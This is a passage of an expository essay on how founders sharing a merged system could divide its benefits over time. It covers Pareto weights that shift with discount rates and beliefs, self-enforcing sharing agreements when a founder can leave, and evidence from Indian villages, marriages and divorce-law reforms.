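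Wu and colleagues accept any division of the joint payoff that gives each neighbour at least what it would get by leaving while the other two stayed together. They derive the exact condition under which such a division exists at every moment. They then give each neighbour the value of leaving plus a fixed share of the surplus. They calculate that the payments needed to maintain this division over time rise and fall with the seasons.

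This schedule is time-consistent as long as the shares of the surplus stay fixed. It is not strongly time-consistent, because cutting emissions costs the neighbours money immediately while the benefit of cleaner surroundings builds up slowly. A neighbour that starts with a large share of the surplus bears much of the early cost. If the three then agree to reduce its share, it may end up with less than if it had left at the start. Founders who expect to revise their shares would need to settle these costs before the new shares take effect, for instance by repaying whoever bore them.

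## Founders with different beliefs or different patience

Even maximizing a fixed weighted sum of the founders' utilities leads to the same plan later only if the founders have the same discount rate and beliefs. Otherwise, an efficient plan has to shift weight from one founder to the other over time, and the founder who loses weight has a reason to renegotiate the plan.

### A patient founder and an impatient one

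Suppose founder A has a discount factor of 0.9 and founder B one of 0.5, and they give their utilities equal weight at the founding, in period 0. Seen from then, a unit of A's utility in period t counts for 0.9<sup>t</sup> and a unit of B's for 0.5<sup>t</sup>. A's part of the total weight in period t is therefore

0.9<sup>t</sup> / (0.9<sup>t</sup> + 0.5<sup>t</sup>).

| Period | A's effective weight | B's effective weight |
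|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
| 3 | 85% | 15% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |

With logarithmic utility, each founder's share again equals its weight, so A gets 50 units in period 0 and 95 in period 5. If the founders meet in period 1 and set the weights back to 50–50, A gets 50 units instead of the 64 it expected. If they reset the weights every period, A never gets more than 50.

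The shift in weight works like the repayment of a loan. Suppose that utility equals units, and that A gives B 10 units now in return for 15 next period. The repayment is worth 13.5 to A today, so A gains 3.5. It costs B 7.5 in today's terms, so B gains 2.5. But if the founders start again from an even split next period, they cancel the debt. A would foresee this and refuse to lend, and both would lose their gains.

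If the founders divide what they produce, the less patient one eventually gets almost nothing under any efficient plan that gives both some weight. In the survey *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Pakhnin (2021) thinks this makes the idea of efficiency problematic, because even a tiny difference in patience leads to the same extreme. But reaching it can take a long time. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, A's weight takes more than 260 periods to reach 95 percent.

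### One result for both founders

Founders cannot lend to each other in this way when they share a single result, such as a security system that protects both. Suppose the merged system can finish a simple upgrade now, worth 10 units to each founder, or a better one next period, worth 14 to each. With equal weights, the simple upgrade scores 10 + 10 = 20 and the better one scores 14 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 19.6, so the system chooses the simple one.

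If both dates move back by one period, the simple upgrade scores 10 × 1.4 = 14 and the better one scores 14 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 14.84, so the system plans to wait. But if the founders reset the weights when period 1 arrives, the system faces the original choice and takes the simple upgrade. A always wanted to wait and B never did, so neither founder has changed its mind. Economists call this pattern present bias.

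The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that other ways of combining the founders' preferences run into the same trouble. Their theorem covers people who all consume the same stream and who each discount it at a constant rate. It asks for a smooth collective utility function that meets two conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one stream to another, so does the collective.
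- **Time consistency.** The ranking of two streams stays the same if both are pushed back by a period and the same consumption is put in front of each. Periods in which two streams are identical don't affect the ranking either.

If everyone's discount factor is different, the only collective utility function that meets both conditions is one person's own. If the two founders' discount factors were 0.9 and 0.5, the system would have to serve only A or only B. Jackson and Yariv call such a function dictatorial, but Pakhnin points out that this is a weaker criticism than usual, because the "dictator" could be whoever has the median patience and so could change with the group's members.

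The obvious compromise, a discount factor of 0.7, fails the unanimity test. Suppose utility equals units and a change of plan would give each founder 4.7 units more now, 14 fewer next period and 10 more the period after. The change is worth

- 4.7 − 12.6 + 8.1 = 0.2 to A
- 4.7 − 7 + 2.5 = 0.2 to B
- 4.7 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.2 to a system that discounts at 0.7.

The system would turn down a change that both founders want. B likes the early gain and A likes the late one, but the compromise discount factor gives too much weight to the loss in between. Jackson and Yariv (2011), a working paper with the same main title, proves that such a change exists for any discount factor between the founders' own.

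Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 choose among a level stream and two uneven ones. One majority prefers the first uneven stream to the level one, another prefers the second uneven stream to the first, and a third prefers the level stream to the second uneven one. Delegates who voted on such plans could keep switching from one to another without settling. According to Pakhnin, they can avoid this if each delegate nominates its favourite plan and they vote only on those. The plan of the delegate with the median discount factor then wins, but compromises that nobody nominated can't be chosen.

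### Choosing for other people in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people make such choices for others. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices between sets of payments for a group of three. After each choice, the computer paid another participant what one randomly chosen member of the group would have received.

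The participants didn't have to wait for the money. Jackson and Yariv gave the imaginary group members different discount factors and calculated what each payment stream was worth to each member. In one choice, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. An early payment was worth 105 cents to each of them, and a larger, later one was worth 32 cents to the first and 144 to the second. When both payments came one period later, the early one was worth 21 cents to the first member and 95 to the second, and the later one was worth 6 and 130. The third member got 80 cents in every case.

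More than a third of the participants chose the early payment in the first case and the late one in the second. Across all such choices, 75 percent of participants were present-biased, and only one of the 60 was time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. The rest were future-biased or showed no clear pattern. Just under a third of all participants chose as if they were adding up the payments, and the others also cared about inequality.

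### Weights that depend on the date

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency asks for too much. They keep the usual meaning, that the rest of the original plan stays best, and separate it from two other properties:

- **Time invariance.** The ranking of future streams is the same at every date.
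- **Stationarity.** At any one date, pushing two streams back by the same delay doesn't change their ranking.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. As the upgrade example shows, a system that gives weight to two founders with different patience cannot be stationary, so it must also lack time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv's theorem assumes time invariance, so the system must lack time consistency. In their working paper, they acknowledge that some economists define consistency as sticking to one's plans, and add that the two ideas are similar when people judge streams in the same way every period.

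If the system doesn't have to be time-invariant, it can be consistent by using the weights in the table above. In period 1 it gives A 64 percent and B 36 percent. Waiting for the better upgrade then scores 14 × (0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5) = 10.6, compared with 10 for the simple one, so the system waits as planned. Millner and Heal prove that weighted sums are time-consistent only if the weights change in this way. The system also follows the same plan if it keeps the original 50–50 weights and always counts utility from the founding, including what the founders have already enjoyed.

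Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, shows that these changing weights follow from efficient saving and sharing in a group that owns its capital jointly. Each period, the group multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Millner and Heal defend dated weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who judges every date the same way would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada to make their remaining shares equal again. Most people would find that unfair to Bertha. Founders who stay in a merger from start to finish are in much the same position as the twins.

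But Millner and Heal think time invariance may describe decisions better when one group succeeds another. In their example, each generation decides how much of a country's oil to extract, and past generations have no say. A merger could come to resemble this case if founders keep replacing their delegates and the new ones feel no loyalty to a bargain that gave their side its benefits years ago.

Both results are correct, but they concern different questions. Jackson and Yariv show that no efficient system can both serve more than one founder and treat every date alike. Millner and Heal show that an efficient system serving several founders can still keep to its plan if it keeps track of when it started. A fixed-weight merger could have dated weights built in. In a continuing bargain, founders with equal bargaining power at every meeting would tend to reset the weights, and B's gain from a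 reset would grow each period.

Millner and Heal are also right about Jackson and Yariv's experiment. A test of time consistency has to let people choose a plan, carry out its first period and then choose again, but the participants never returned to an earlier choice. The experiment shows that people who choose for a mixed group depart from stationarity, as anyone who cares about all its members should. It doesn't show how many of them would have overturned their own plans.

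### Groups that choose again later

In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) asked 60 people at the University of Rennes to choose repeatedly, in three sessions four weeks apart. They put them in groups of five, and each group had to decide what earlier payment would be as good as 500 euros four weeks later. The members compared their answers in four straw polls and then voted, and the median vote became the group's decision.

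Denant-Boemont and colleagues classified 83 percent of groups as patient, compared with 30 percent of individual members. When groups faced the same dated choice again four weeks later, their answers did not change significantly. The choices of a simulated planner, which combined the members' private answers, changed significantly in one of two comparisons.

This result is encouraging for founders who keep talking, but most of the groups were consistent because they hardly discounted the future. A group that always values 500 euros next month the same as 500 euros now has no reason to reverse its decisions. We can learn little from the result about founders who insist on their own discount rates.

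A field experiment found the opposite. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, asked 425 community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits between two days that were a week apart, either alone or in random pairs. The workers chose once a week before the first day and again when it came. On that day, individuals assigned it about 9 percent fewer visits than they had a week earlier, and pairs assigned it about 13 percent fewer. The more present-biased member of a pair had more influence on its choices.

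Chaudhry and Hussain argue that work reveals time preferences better than money, because people can borrow and save money outside an experiment. But the health workers were inconsistent even when they chose alone, so the 13 percent only partly results from combining different people. The extra 4 points are closer to the effect that matters for a merger.

Evidence from real households is harder to interpret. In *Consume Now or Later?*, Adams-Prassl, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) find that household spending fits a model whose members have stable but different preferences and renegotiate. They think this explains why households look inconsistent. Millner and Heal think the same results often fit a household that follows one consistent plan with changing weights.

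### How evidence changes the weights

Differences in belief affect the weights much as differences in patience do. Suppose A and B have the same discount factor but disagree about what the merged system will observe. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the efficient policy for this case, extending Critch's earlier work, which let the weights shift with the evidence.

Take a single observation first. An efficient policy still maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, but each founder now uses its own beliefs. Let P<sub>A</sub>(o) be the probability that A gave in advance to observation o, and let E<sub>A</sub>(o) be the utility that A would expect after seeing it. These expectations depend on what the system does next. The sum is

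w<sub>A</sub> × (total of P<sub>A</sub>(o)E<sub>A</sub>(o) over all o) + w<sub>B</sub> × (total of P<sub>B</sub>(o)E<sub>B</sub>(o) over all o).

The system can choose a different action for each observation. To make the whole sum as large as possible, it therefore has to maximise the part that belongs to the observation it actually makes:

w<sub>A</sub>P<sub>A</sub>(o)E<sub>A</sub>(o) + w<sub>B</sub>P<sub>B</sub>(o)E<sub>B</sub>(o).

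So each founder's weight is multiplied by the probability that founder assigned to what happened. With a series of observations, the same argument applies backwards from the last decision, and the multiplier is the probability that the founder's prior assigned to everything observed so far, given the system's actions. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-efficient exactly when it follows this rule for some starting weights. If the founders have the same beliefs, the two multipliers are equal and cancel, leaving an ordinary sum with fixed weights.

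The system judges what is good for A by A's beliefs and what is good for B by B's, without merging their opinions into one. The weight each founder gets depends on the evidence. The rule resembles Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

The shifts can add up quickly. Suppose A thinks each of a series of experiments has an 80 percent chance of success, B thinks 50 percent, and they start with equal weights. After five successes, the ratio of A's weight to B's is (0.8 / 0.5)<sup>5</sup>, or about 10.5 to 1. With logarithmic utility, A then gets about 91 of the 100 units. A failure would have shifted weight toward B, multiplying the ratio by 0.4.

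When founders differ in both patience and beliefs, both multipliers apply. Discounting alone shrinks the weight of a founder with a discount factor of 0.5 by a factor of 1.8 each period, relative to a partner with 0.9. To offset this, the less patient founder would have to give every period's evidence 1.8 times the probability that its partner did.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

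If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

No fixed weights can produce this plan. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, halving it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). These scores don't depend on the colour, so whatever the colour, the robot gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, halves the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3.

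The colour can affect the robot's choice only when two options tie. At r = 1/3, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could use the colour to decide between them. But Alice would never get more than half, so she could expect at most 20. At r = 2/3, the same limit applies to Bob. So every fixed weight leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

Shifting weights solve the problem. Alice and Bob start at 50–50. If the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice then has 90 percent of the total weight, which is more than 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60 percent sure of their colour, the weights would have moved to 60–40 and the robot would have cut the cake in half. Both would want this, since a bet would be worth only 18 to each.

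The gain from 20 to 27 exists only in the founders' expectations. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while an even split produces 40. An observer who thought red and green equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each founder. Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If either took the other's confidence as evidence, the disagreement would shrink, and the bet might shrink too.

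### After the bet is settled

Critch and Russell acknowledge that their plan can make a deal more attractive only if the parties will still uphold it after its bets have been settled. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing from the plan and has a strong reason to renegotiate it.

As with the prize of unknown value, Bob can succeed only by stopping the robot until Alice agrees to new terms. A new Nash bargain would then give each of them half the cake. Here, though, they created the inequality themselves by betting.

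Alice would foresee this too. If Bob alone could reopen the plan, she would expect 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than the 20 from an even split, so she would refuse to bet. If both could reopen it, they would always end up with half each, and the gain from betting would disappear.

Critch and Russell leave to future work the case where founders keep active control of the system, though they note that real principals usually do stay involved. This matters because after the five successful experiments, B gets about 9 units, although B could get 20 alone. If B is free to leave, the system has to stop the shift toward A before B's share falls that far. A then has less to win when the evidence favours it, so it will accept less risk of losing.

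## How shares move when a founder could leave

If a founder is free to leave, its partners must give it at least what it could get alone, which is its outside option. This minimum share changes whenever the outside option does. The founders therefore need a rule for what happens when the minimum rises above a founder's current share, and for what happens when it falls back.

### Promises that hold until someone would leave

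Economists first worked out such rules for employment. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988), Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall modelled a worker who dislikes fluctuating pay and a firm that doesn't mind risk. The worker can quit at any time for the market wage, which changes at random, and the firm can replace the worker at that wage. In 1996 Narayana Kocherlakota studied two people who share fluctuating incomes. In *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (2002), Ligon, Thomas and Worrall allowed for parties with different incomes and preferences and tested the theory on village data.

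In this model, founder A compares the whole future of the merger with the whole future outside it. Let a<sub>t</sub> be the units A receives in period t, u the utility of those units and d the discount factor. If leaving in period t would give A a total discounted utility of L<sub>A</sub>(t), A stays as long as

u(a<sub>t</sub>) + d × u(a<sub>t+1</sub>) + d<sup>2</sup> × u(a<sub>t+2</sub>) + … ≥ L<sub>A</sub>(t).

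B has a constraint of the same kind. If the future is uncertain, both sides of each constraint are expected values. A plan is self-enforcing if both constraints hold in every period, whatever has happened so far. The problem is to find the Pareto-efficient plans among the self-enforcing ones.

### Keep the weight unless someone would leave

Suppose both founders have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. If neither could leave, an efficient plan would keep A's share constant. Any fluctuating share would leave both worse off than some constant share, because each founder loses more when its share is low than it gains when its share is high.

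When founders can leave, a change in shares is worthwhile only if it keeps someone in. Ligon and colleagues prove that the best plans follow a simple rule. Each situation has a range of Pareto weights at which both founders would stay. If last period's weight lies within the range, the founders keep it. If it lies outside, they move it to the nearest end of the range, where one founder is just willing to stay, and carry the new weight forward.

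To derive the rule, attach a price to each participation constraint. The price is zero if the founder would stay anyway and positive if it stays only because the terms have improved. Now consider the utility that A receives in period 3. It adds to the founders' weighted sum directly. It also makes A more willing to stay in period 3, and in periods 1 and 2 as well, since A looks ahead. A's weight in period t is therefore its starting weight plus the prices of all its constraints up to then:

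W<sub>A</sub>(t) = w<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>A</sub>(1) + n<sub>A</sub>(2) + … + n<sub>A</sub>(t).

Albert Marcet and Ramon Marimon developed this way of tracking weights, and Mazzocco applied it to families in *Household Intertemporal Behavior*. To continue the plan, the founders need only the current totals, not the full history.

In the running example, the merger produces 100 units per period, and both founders start with a weight of 0.5 and an outside option of 20. In period 2, A unexpectedly receives an offer that would bring it 60 units per period for good. With logarithmic utility, A's share of output equals its share of the total weight, so that share must rise to 60 percent to keep A from leaving. Raising A's weight by 0.25 to 0.75 achieves this, because 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. In period 3 the offer disappears. Neither founder would leave at 60–40, so the weights stay at 0.75 and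 0.5.

Each founder's total can only rise, but A's share can still fall. If B could get 50 units by leaving in period 4, B's total would also rise to 0.75 and the founders would return to a 50–50 split, whether A had been getting 60 units or 75. Once a founder's threat to leave forces a change, earlier history no longer affects the terms. Ligon and colleagues show that this implies Kocherlakota's result that the division settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts.

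With more than two founders, the others each give up part of their share to keep one from leaving. If four founders get 25 units each and one of them could get 40 by leaving, that founder's share rises to 40 and the other three drop to 20 each.

### Three answers to a rise and a fall

The founders could instead respond to A's offer by splitting the gains over their outside options anew each period, or by matching A's option only while it exceeds A's usual share, as in the outside-option principle for a single round of bargaining. Coate and Ravallion's model of mutual insurance (1993), which Ligon and colleagues compare with their own, works in the second way, since past payments don't affect present ones. The table shows A's share when its option rises from 20 to 60 and then falls back to 20, with each change coming as a surprise that both founders think is permanent.

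| Rule | A's option is 20 | It rises to 60 | It falls back to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the gains anew each period | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Match the option only while it binds | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Efficient long-term agreement | 50 | 60 | 60 |

The long-term agreement requires A to accept that a rise to only 40 would bring it nothing, as under the outside-option principle.

It also requires B to keep compensating A for an offer that no longer exists. A different example shows why. Suppose two periods remain, neither founder discounts the second, and leaving would bring A 75 units now and 48 next period. With logarithmic utility, a founder ranks two-period plans by multiplying its units in the two periods. Leaving scores 75 × 48 = 3,600, so A will stay for 60 units in each period, which scores the same. But if A expects its share to drop to 50 next period, it will need 72 now, because 72 × 50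 is also 3,600. A would then receive 122 units in total instead of 120.

A is equally well off under both plans. B gets 40 and 40 under the first, which scores 1,600, and 28 and 50 under the second, which scores 1,400. B therefore does better by promising A 60 in each period. Next period B will want to give A less, since A could then get only 48 elsewhere. But if A expects B to break the promise, B has to give A 72 at the start.

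This argument depends on the founders' dislike of fluctuating shares. If utility equalled units, A would need 123 units over the two periods and wouldn't care when it received them. The argument also depends on the founders foreseeing that A's offer might lapse. If they were sure it was permanent, they would have no reason to prefer promising A 60 units for good over promising 60 for as long as the offer lasts.

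A founder with a lasting claim to 60 units also has more reason to seek such an offer, even a brief one. If the two outside options ever add up to more than 100 units, no division can keep both founders in the merger.

### How much the founders can share

Outside options can also change every period, as when each founder has its own income and pools it with the other's. Suppose A and B each earn 100 units per period, but each has a 10 percent chance of losing half of that in any period. With full insurance, a founder with 100 would give 25 to a partner with 50. The richer founder could instead leave and keep all 100.

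Ligon and colleagues calculate that in this case, with logarithmic utility and no other penalty for leaving, full insurance lasts if the discount factor is above 0.965. If it is below about 0.86, the founders share nothing. Between these values, they share part of the loss, and the founder that received help pays some of it back.

| Discount factor | Help from the luckier founder | Repayment in each later period when both earn 100 |
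|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 23.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The repayments raise the helper's future share, which makes it willing to give more now. They resemble interest on a loan, but they stop the next time only one founder has a loss. The founders then drop the old debt, and whichever founder had the new loss receives the same help as the last one did and starts making repayments.

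Large enough penalties for leaving make any full-insurance plan self-enforcing, however little the founders care about the future. Smaller penalties have a partial effect. If A could get 60 units per period outside the merger but would owe an exit fee equivalent to 5 units per period, A would stay for 55. A fee of 10 would keep the split at 50–50.

Enforcing a penalty usually costs something. Koeppl (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Risk Sharing when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, lets two parties decide how much to spend each period on a threat to punish whoever leaves. A little enforcement costs almost nothing, and each further amount costs more. Koeppl finds that the parties should spend something on enforcement whenever full insurance would not last without it, but that they should always adjust their shares over time as well. The more unequal their promised shares become, the more they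 should spend on enforcement, at least when there are only two possible income levels.

Deposits are another kind of penalty. *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov 2026) considers an insurance platform that always keeps its promises and members who may not. Suppose a member earns either 150 or 50 units each period with equal probability and has a discount factor of 0.7. A platform that just breaks even cannot promise this member 100 units in every period, because the member would leave when earning 150. The best it can offer is about 93 units until the member first earns 150 and about 102 from then on. The share stays at that higher level because the member doesn't want to leave and the platform cannot.

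Suppose the member has to deposit just over 10 units each period before learning its income, and loses the deposit if it leaves. The platform can then offer a steady 100. But deposits don't help if the platform cannot see the member's income. A member in a good period could stay, claim to be in a bad one and collect the payout. The deposit doesn't discourage this lie, because the member pays the same deposit whether or not it lies. A merged system may face this problem if founders keep separate businesses whose profits it cannot check.

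In a large merger, several founders might leave together and insure each other. In *Coalition-Proof Risk Sharing Under Frictions*, Cole, Krueger and colleagues (2020) assume that any attempt to form a group succeeds with a fixed probability, which reflects how easily people come to trust each other. With the same incomes of 150 and 50 and a discount factor of 0.9, full insurance would easily survive if members could leave only alone. If they can leave together, it survives only if at least 31 percent of breakaway attempts would fail. The trust that helps a group form also makes it easier for the lucky members to set up a new group without the others.

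### Threats that nobody wants to cancel

Ligon and colleagues start by assuming that the parties never cooperate again after a breach, but both founders would rather cancel that threat than carry it out. The founders can replace it with a threat that wastes nothing. If B keeps units it had agreed to hand over, they move to the efficient division that gives B just enough to stay. With outside options of 20 units each, B gets 20 and A gets 80. B is no better off than it would be alone, so the new threat deters B as much as the old one did. A will not agree to reopen the division, because 80 is the most it can get without driving B away. If A commits the breach, A gets 20 and B gets 80.

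Every threat in this plan is an efficient division, so the plan passes Farrell and Maskin's weak test for renegotiation-proofness. Ligon and colleagues note that other economists have shown the same for stronger tests in closely related models.

The plan assumes that A can hold B to 20 units after a breach. If they instead bargained after the breach, as in Miller and Watson's model, B would get part of the 60-unit surplus, and the founders would have to be more patient to share as much.

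### Three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested the updating rule on data from Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara, three farming villages in southern India. Households there help each other through gifts and loans that no court enforces. Robert Townsend had earlier found that the villagers shared a good deal of risk, but that a household's consumption still rose and fell with its own income, which would not happen under full insurance.

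The test used six years of data on 34 households in Aurepalle and 36 in each of the other two villages. Ligon and colleagues treated each household as one party and the rest of its village as the other. They set each household's starting weight from its consumption in the first year and applied the updating rule to its actual income in later years. They also predicted consumption under no sharing, under full insurance, and under help that ignores past payments. The table shows the correlation between each set of predictions and the logarithm of actual consumption.

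| Predictions based on | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Full insurance | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Limited commitment, past payments ignored | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Limited commitment, updating rule | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Assuming limited commitment clearly improves the predictions, but the updating rule adds little to the simpler model in which shares go back to where they started. These correlations are therefore much better evidence that the freedom to leave restricts sharing than that a raised share persists.

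The updating rule did better at explaining changes. When a household's share of village income rose by 1 percentage point, its share of consumption rose by about 0.28 points in Aurepalle, 0.12 in Shirapur and 0.13 in Kanzara. When Ligon and colleagues chose the model's parameters to fit such changes, it predicted about 0.13 in all three villages. That is close to the actual figures for Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the figure for Aurepalle, though they describe the match as close. The remaining errors in predicted consumption were almost unrelated to income, so the model accounted for most of what had puzzled Townsend.

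With those parameters, however, the model predicted much more inequality than the villages had. Richer households consumed less than it predicted. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to levels of consumption instead, it matched inequality better but predicted almost no response to changes in income. They could not find parameters that explained both the inequality and the response to income.

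One possible reason is that the model leaves out saving. Ligon and colleagues scaled incomes down so that each village consumed everything it earned, but recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times consumption. A household with savings can get by on its own more easily, so its outside option may be better than the model assumes. Ligon and colleagues also suggest that richer households may differ in size or in their attitude to risk.

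### Wages and bargaining power in marriage

Marriages offer a better test of persistence, because researchers can follow what happens to each partner for years after a change. Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, distinguish three kinds of couple:

- With full commitment, the spouses settle their weights for good, and later news about either one's prospects doesn't affect them.
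- With no commitment, they bargain afresh each period, so only current news matters.
- With limited commitment, current news matters if it would make someone leave, and past news matters because earlier changes in weight persist.

In the running example, these couples would give A shares of 50–50–50, 50–70–50 and 50–60–60 respectively.

Early tests could reject only full commitment. Mazzocco's *Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (2007) used a large American survey of consumer spending and strongly rejected the hypothesis that spouses can commit to future divisions. But as Theloudis and colleagues point out, the same evidence would fit couples with no commitment at all.

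In *Household Sharing and Commitment*, Lise and Yamada (2019) find that spouses' relative wages when they marry strongly affect the wife's weight in household decisions. Later surprises in relative wages have a much smaller effect, which is statistically significant only when the surprise is large. This is some evidence that couples don't bargain afresh each year, because couples who did should respond to small surprises too. But small effects are harder to detect, so this result alone isn't conclusive.

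Theloudis and colleagues look for effects of past surprises using two decades of data on married couples from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since the 1960s. A spouse who gains influence over the household's decisions should work less, while the other spouse works more. But a higher wage also changes how much a person wants to work for reasons other than bargaining, such as having more money or earning more per hour. Theloudis and colleagues separate these effects from those of bargaining.

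They find the pattern that limited commitment predicts. Good news about a spouse's wage reduced that spouse's work and increased the partner's, and news from several earlier periods had effects in the same direction. They reject both full commitment and no commitment for the sample as a whole, but many couples behaved as if fully committed. Couples in which both spouses are much better off married than divorced would behave this way even if they were free to leave, because no wage change in the data would have made either spouse want to.

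Velilla, Theloudis and colleagues (2026) extend the test to 15 European countries in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labour Supply*, using data from 2005 to 2019. Their version can also reject limited commitment, because the theory predicts the direction of each effect. The test rejects full commitment and no commitment in all but four countries, and it does not reject limited commitment.

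These results favour the 50–60–60 path over the other two, at least as a description of what couples do. The evidence is indirect, since the surveys record hours of work and not who decides what. A past wage change might also have lasting effects for other reasons. For instance, a husband who took on extra work when his wife's position improved may find it hard to cut back.

### When one spouse no longer needs the other's consent

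Changes in divorce law alter outside options without changing anyone's wage. In the 1960s, most American couples could divorce only if both agreed or one proved fault. *Yours, Mine and Ours* (Voena 2013) studies what happened when states began to let either spouse end the marriage alone. Three states allowed this in 1970 and thirty-five did by 1990. A spouse who expected a good life after divorce could now credibly threaten to leave, because the other could no longer refuse the divorce.

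How well each spouse would live after a divorce depended on how their state divided property. Community-property states split a couple's assets equally, while title-based states let each spouse keep whatever was in their own name. The reform should therefore have helped wives most in community-property states, if they had been getting less than half within the marriage.

Voena compared couples before and after the reform in each kind of state, using only couples who had married before the law changed so that the results wouldn't reflect different choices about whom to marry. In community-property states, wives became 5.8 percentage points less likely to have a job, and time-use surveys suggest that they gained leisure. Couples' assets in these states rose by about $12,000 in 1990 prices, or 16 percent. Voena found no significant change in wives' employment or couples' assets in title-based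 states.

To work out who gained, Voena fits a model in which each spouse's weight rises whenever that spouse would otherwise leave. The American Economic Association's *How do divorce laws affect the financial lives of married couples?* (2015) summarises the published estimates. Before the reform, a wife's weight was about 40 percent of her husband's. The reform raised wives' share of consumption from 39 to 41 percent on average. The average gain was small, as the updating rule implies, since most wives would not have left at the old terms and so gained nothing. Wives who were close to leaving gained much more.

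In Voena's model, spouses also insure each other less well after the reform, because either may leave, or threaten to, when the other loses a job or falls ill. Similarly, if founders who could once leave only by joint consent adopted free exit, a founder with a poor share could credibly threaten to leave, but each would have less reason to count on its partner's help.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Only a few states had community property before the reforms, so other developments in those states could have affected the results. Also, wives' employment fell at once, but the drop faded over the following years. The updating rule would keep a wife's weight at its new level, so the fading must have some other cause.

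The rule also predicts which shocks will end a marriage. If one spouse's wage rises, the couple can usually prevent a divorce by raising that spouse's share. A large fall in one spouse's wage is more likely to end the marriage, because the couple has less to divide and the other spouse has to support a partner who contributes less. *The price of breaking up* (2025) finds that in American data, large wage losses make divorce significantly more likely, while wage gains have no effect.

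## Spending on outside options and neglecting the merger

Harvests and divorce laws change people's outside options whether or not they want them to, but founders can also change theirs on purpose. What a founder builds, where it puts its best people and which policies it accepts today all affect the next negotiation. A founder may therefore do what strengthens its bargaining position instead of what produces the most for the merger.

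### Paying the whole cost for half the gain

Suppose founder A can spend x units training its engineers to run the merged system better, which adds 8√x units to joint output. B can see the result, but the founders can't describe the training precisely enough to put it in a contract. The best amount to spend is 16 units, which raises output by 32 for a net gain of 16.

A will spend only 4. The cost is sunk by the time the founders bargain over the extra output, and they split that output equally. A therefore gets 4√x from spending x, and A's net gain is largest when x is 4. Output then rises by 16 and each founder gets 8, though B spent nothing. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The seller in Maskin and Moore's example faced the same problem and wouldn't spend 6 units to add 10 to a good's value.

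In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) analysed how ownership affects such investments. The owner of an asset holds the residual rights of control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Suppose A owns the data centre that runs the system. During a dispute, A could use its engineers' new skills there, though they would be worth only half as much as in the merger. Training then raises A's disagreement payoff by 4√x. A gets this 4√x plus half of the remaining 4√x, or 6√x, so it spends 9 units and the net gain rises from 12 to 15.

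Moore explains in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* that each party gives half weight to what its investment adds inside the relationship and half to what it would add outside. The investment is still too small because skills are worth less outside. Ownership also has a drawback, because B's engineers would need the same data centre. Suppose B's training is more productive and adds 16√x inside the merger and half that outside with the data centre. The table shows the net gains.

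| | From A's training | From B's training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns the data centre | 15 | 48 | 63 |
| B owns the data centre | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Both spend the best amount | 16 | 64 | 80 |

B should own the data centre here, even though A will then train its engineers less.

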